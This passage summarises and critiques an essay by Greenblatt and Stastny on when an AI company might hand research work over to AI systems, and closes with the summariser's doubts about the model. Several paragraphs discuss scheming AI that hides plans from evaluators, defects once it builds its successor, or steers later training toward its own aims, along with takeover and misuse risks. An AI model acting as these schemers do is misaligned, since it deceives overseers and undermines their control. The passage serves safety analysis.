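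Companies will probably neglect this kind of training unless someone pushes for it, because customers can't compare how well two systems handle questions whose answers take ten years to emerge. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest starting with skills that people can score and that might carry over to such questions, such as forecasting and making decisions in games where the player is unsure how the world works. They also suggest having many experts write and mark examples, even at the last minute. Safety researchers outside the companies could build such exercises, but publishing them would help competitors too.

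### Objections

Once people have stopped checking, an undetected schemer could influence how the company trains its next systems and make them serve its own aims. Greenblatt and Stastny concede that recovering from a handoff to schemers "isn't really a promising hope", even if the schemers are fairly weak. For a company that takes few precautions, they expect somewhat more of the risk to come from poor judgement than from scheming. For a careful company with months of lead time, they think most of the remaining risk comes from scheming, which their essay sets aside.

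Any defence has to work before the handoff. In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, an earlier essay on the same idea, one participant considered an AI that carries out six-month tasks safely but plans to defect once it is responsible for building its successor, and suggested that evaluators might be able to detect this plan. Detection would be easier with a weaker system, but this argument is much less convincing if the weakest system that can do the work can already hide such plans. GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor had, so a company could run into this problem before it has a system worth handing work to.

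The claim that weaker systems are less likely to scheme may also be wrong. Some bad habits come from flawed training tasks and inaccurate grading. If larger models learn much more from each example, developers could train them on fewer tasks and have people grade each one carefully. More capable systems would still be better at hiding bad aims, but they might be less likely to have them.

The model leaves out the value of waiting. It treats handing over to schemers after one month as no worse than doing so after six, although in those five months a competitor might suffer a setback or governments might intervene. If there were a 5% chance each month of an event that removed the need for a handoff, a company that handed over five months earlier would give up a 23% chance of avoiding it (1 − 0.95⁵). The risk of theft, however, favours an earlier handoff. A competitor could use a stolen, highly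 capable AI system to catch up, so a company with poor security has another reason to stop at a weaker one.

Someone could also misuse trustworthy systems. A chief executive or government that wanted to seize power would benefit from AI that was good at strategy, and early training in conceptual reasoning would improve that skill. Closer oversight inside the company offers little protection against this, because the people attempting the takeover might control the safeguards.

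Finally, companies may never hand over work deliberately, as Greenblatt and Larsen predict. To do so, a company would have to admit that it was about to trust its systems with almost everything and therefore needed strong evidence that they were safe. It could avoid admitting this by handing over only commercially useful work while it kept scaling, which already involves most of the risk. If people kept checking the rest of the work, they would still slow the research, and better conceptual reasoning would mainly make the systems more dangerous.

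Companies also have a reason not to want systems with good judgement. An honest system might tell its developer's staff that the company has been reckless, and managers could respond by training it not to. Even if the system stayed honest, leaders might ignore its advice to slow down. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. A handoff to wise and well-meaning systems would achieve much less at a company with such leaders.

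### The author's doubts about the model

The summary's author thinks the arguments for an early handoff are broadly correct but doubts that a model like this can establish the case for one. A responsible company might not be in the lead, or might have no chance of building broadly aligned systems in time. The model gives only the direction of each effect (for example, more evaluation makes scheming less likely), with no units or equations to show its size. Even with equations, someone would have to estimate unknown quantities, including the workload.

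The author also has a deeper doubt about planning this way, because the conclusion depends on many uncertain steps, could change with the strategic situation, and may leave out something crucial. The author suggests it might be wiser to follow simpler rules that hold up in many situations, such as being transparent and not doing things one expects to cause a catastrophe directly.
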